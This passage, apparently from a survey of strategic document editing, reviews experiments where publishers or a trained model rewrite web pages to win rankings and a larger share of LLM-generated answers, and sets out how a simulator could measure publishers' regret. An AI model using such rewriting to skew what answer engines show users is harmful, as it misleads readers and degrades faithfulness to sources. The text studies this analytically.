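| Web | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| News | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| Debate | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

Average quality hardly changed, except for a small rise in retail and a larger fall in books. The correlation between looking like a winner and quality fell in all six domains, but it was weak from the start and fluctuated. In news, it was 0.19 in round 15, higher than at the beginning.

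As a control, Gao and colleagues ran three of the domains with random features as targets. The correlation fell by 0.04 in news, compared with 0.10 in the main experiment, and didn't fall in retail or debate, where it had fallen by 0.05 and 0.07. This suggests that chasing the ranking caused some of the decline. The comparison is less clear for debate, because the correlation in the control started at 0.01 and had little room to fall. Documents hardly became more alike in any domain, unlike the students' texts.

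*CHASE* provides no evidence about regret. Gao and colleagues didn't measure it, and the simulated publishers made no choices of their own because the program told them which features to change and in which direction. Their edits didn't take into account what rivals might do next or whether earlier edits had worked.

### Adapting to rivals on the page

The experiment in *Beyond the Vacuum* comes closest to a regret calculation. The paper defines 15 instructions for rewriting a page, such as adding statistics or shortening the text, which can be combined in 32,768 ways. It trains a small language model to read all five documents for a query and choose a combination of instructions for one of them. The paper measures success by the page's share of the generated answer, with earlier sentences counting more.

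| Method | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.0% |
| Best single instruction, used for every query | 23.4% |
| Best earlier method | 28.0% |
| Trained model | 32.6% |
| Separate search for each query | 39.0% |

If each query counts as a round, the trained model's average regret compared with the 15 single instructions is about −9 percentage points. But the benchmark should include every combination of instructions, and the researchers do not report what the best fixed combination would have earned. The separate search doesn't provide that figure, because it can choose a different combination for each query.

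The model reportedly reaches 84% of the level found by the search, but that figure includes the 20% share a page gets without any rewriting. The model achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over that share.

It also performs fairly well under competition, since its share fell by only 11.4% when the number of rivals who rewrote their pages rose from none to all four. However, the score for faithfulness to the original page was 4.9, compared with 8.3 without rewriting. In the publishers' game, this departure would lower the publisher's payoff, so a method that wins more exposure could still leave her worse off. The model also does not learn from one query to the next. It reacts to the rivals it can see, which is useful but different from reducing regret over time.

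### How a simulator could measure regret

A simulator can supply everything that is missing on the web. *CSP* (2025), for example, simulates ranking competitions between language models that act as authors. Regret could be computed in such a system as follows:

1. Define the payoff, for instance 1 for first place minus λ times the distance from the initial document.
2. Run the competition and save every document from every round.
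3. Collect alternatives that the publisher could have written. These might include her own earlier documents, rewritten versions of the winners and new texts from several language models.
4. Put each alternative in her place in every round, leave the rivals' documents as they were, and run the ranker again.
5. Add up the payoffs of each alternative, and subtract what she actually earned from the highest total.

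Calculating a publisher's regret takes little computation with a ranker that scores each document separately, as embedding rankers do. Suppose editing has no penalty, the best rival scores between 0.80 and 0.86 over 30 rounds, and one of the alternatives scores 0.87. That text would have won every round, so a publisher who won 18 has a regret of 12. A language model that ranks whole lists requires more computation. With 20 rounds, 200 alternatives and the five orderings that Gao and colleagues use to even out the effect of position, calculating one publisher's regret on one query would take 20,000 rankings.

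The result is only a lower bound, because a better document may be missing from the collection. A large figure would therefore be more conclusive than a small one.

Testing whether a publisher is a no-regret learner also requires looking at how her regret grows. Park and colleagues propose two tests, one of whether average regret falls in significantly more than half of the rounds and one of whether total regret grows more slowly than linearly with time. A publisher can pass both without being a no-regret learner. For example, if her total regret after t rounds is 5 + 0.3t, her average regret falls in every round but never drops below 0.3. Longer runs would help, as would a comparison with Exp3 choosing from the same collection of documents.

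A simulator can also measure policy regret, which takes rivals' reactions into account. The researcher reruns the whole competition with the publisher committed to an alternative document and her rivals free to respond, rather than inserting that document into the old record. This takes at least one full competition per alternative, and several if the models' answers vary. Comparing the two kinds of regret would show how much a publisher's choices change what her rivals write.
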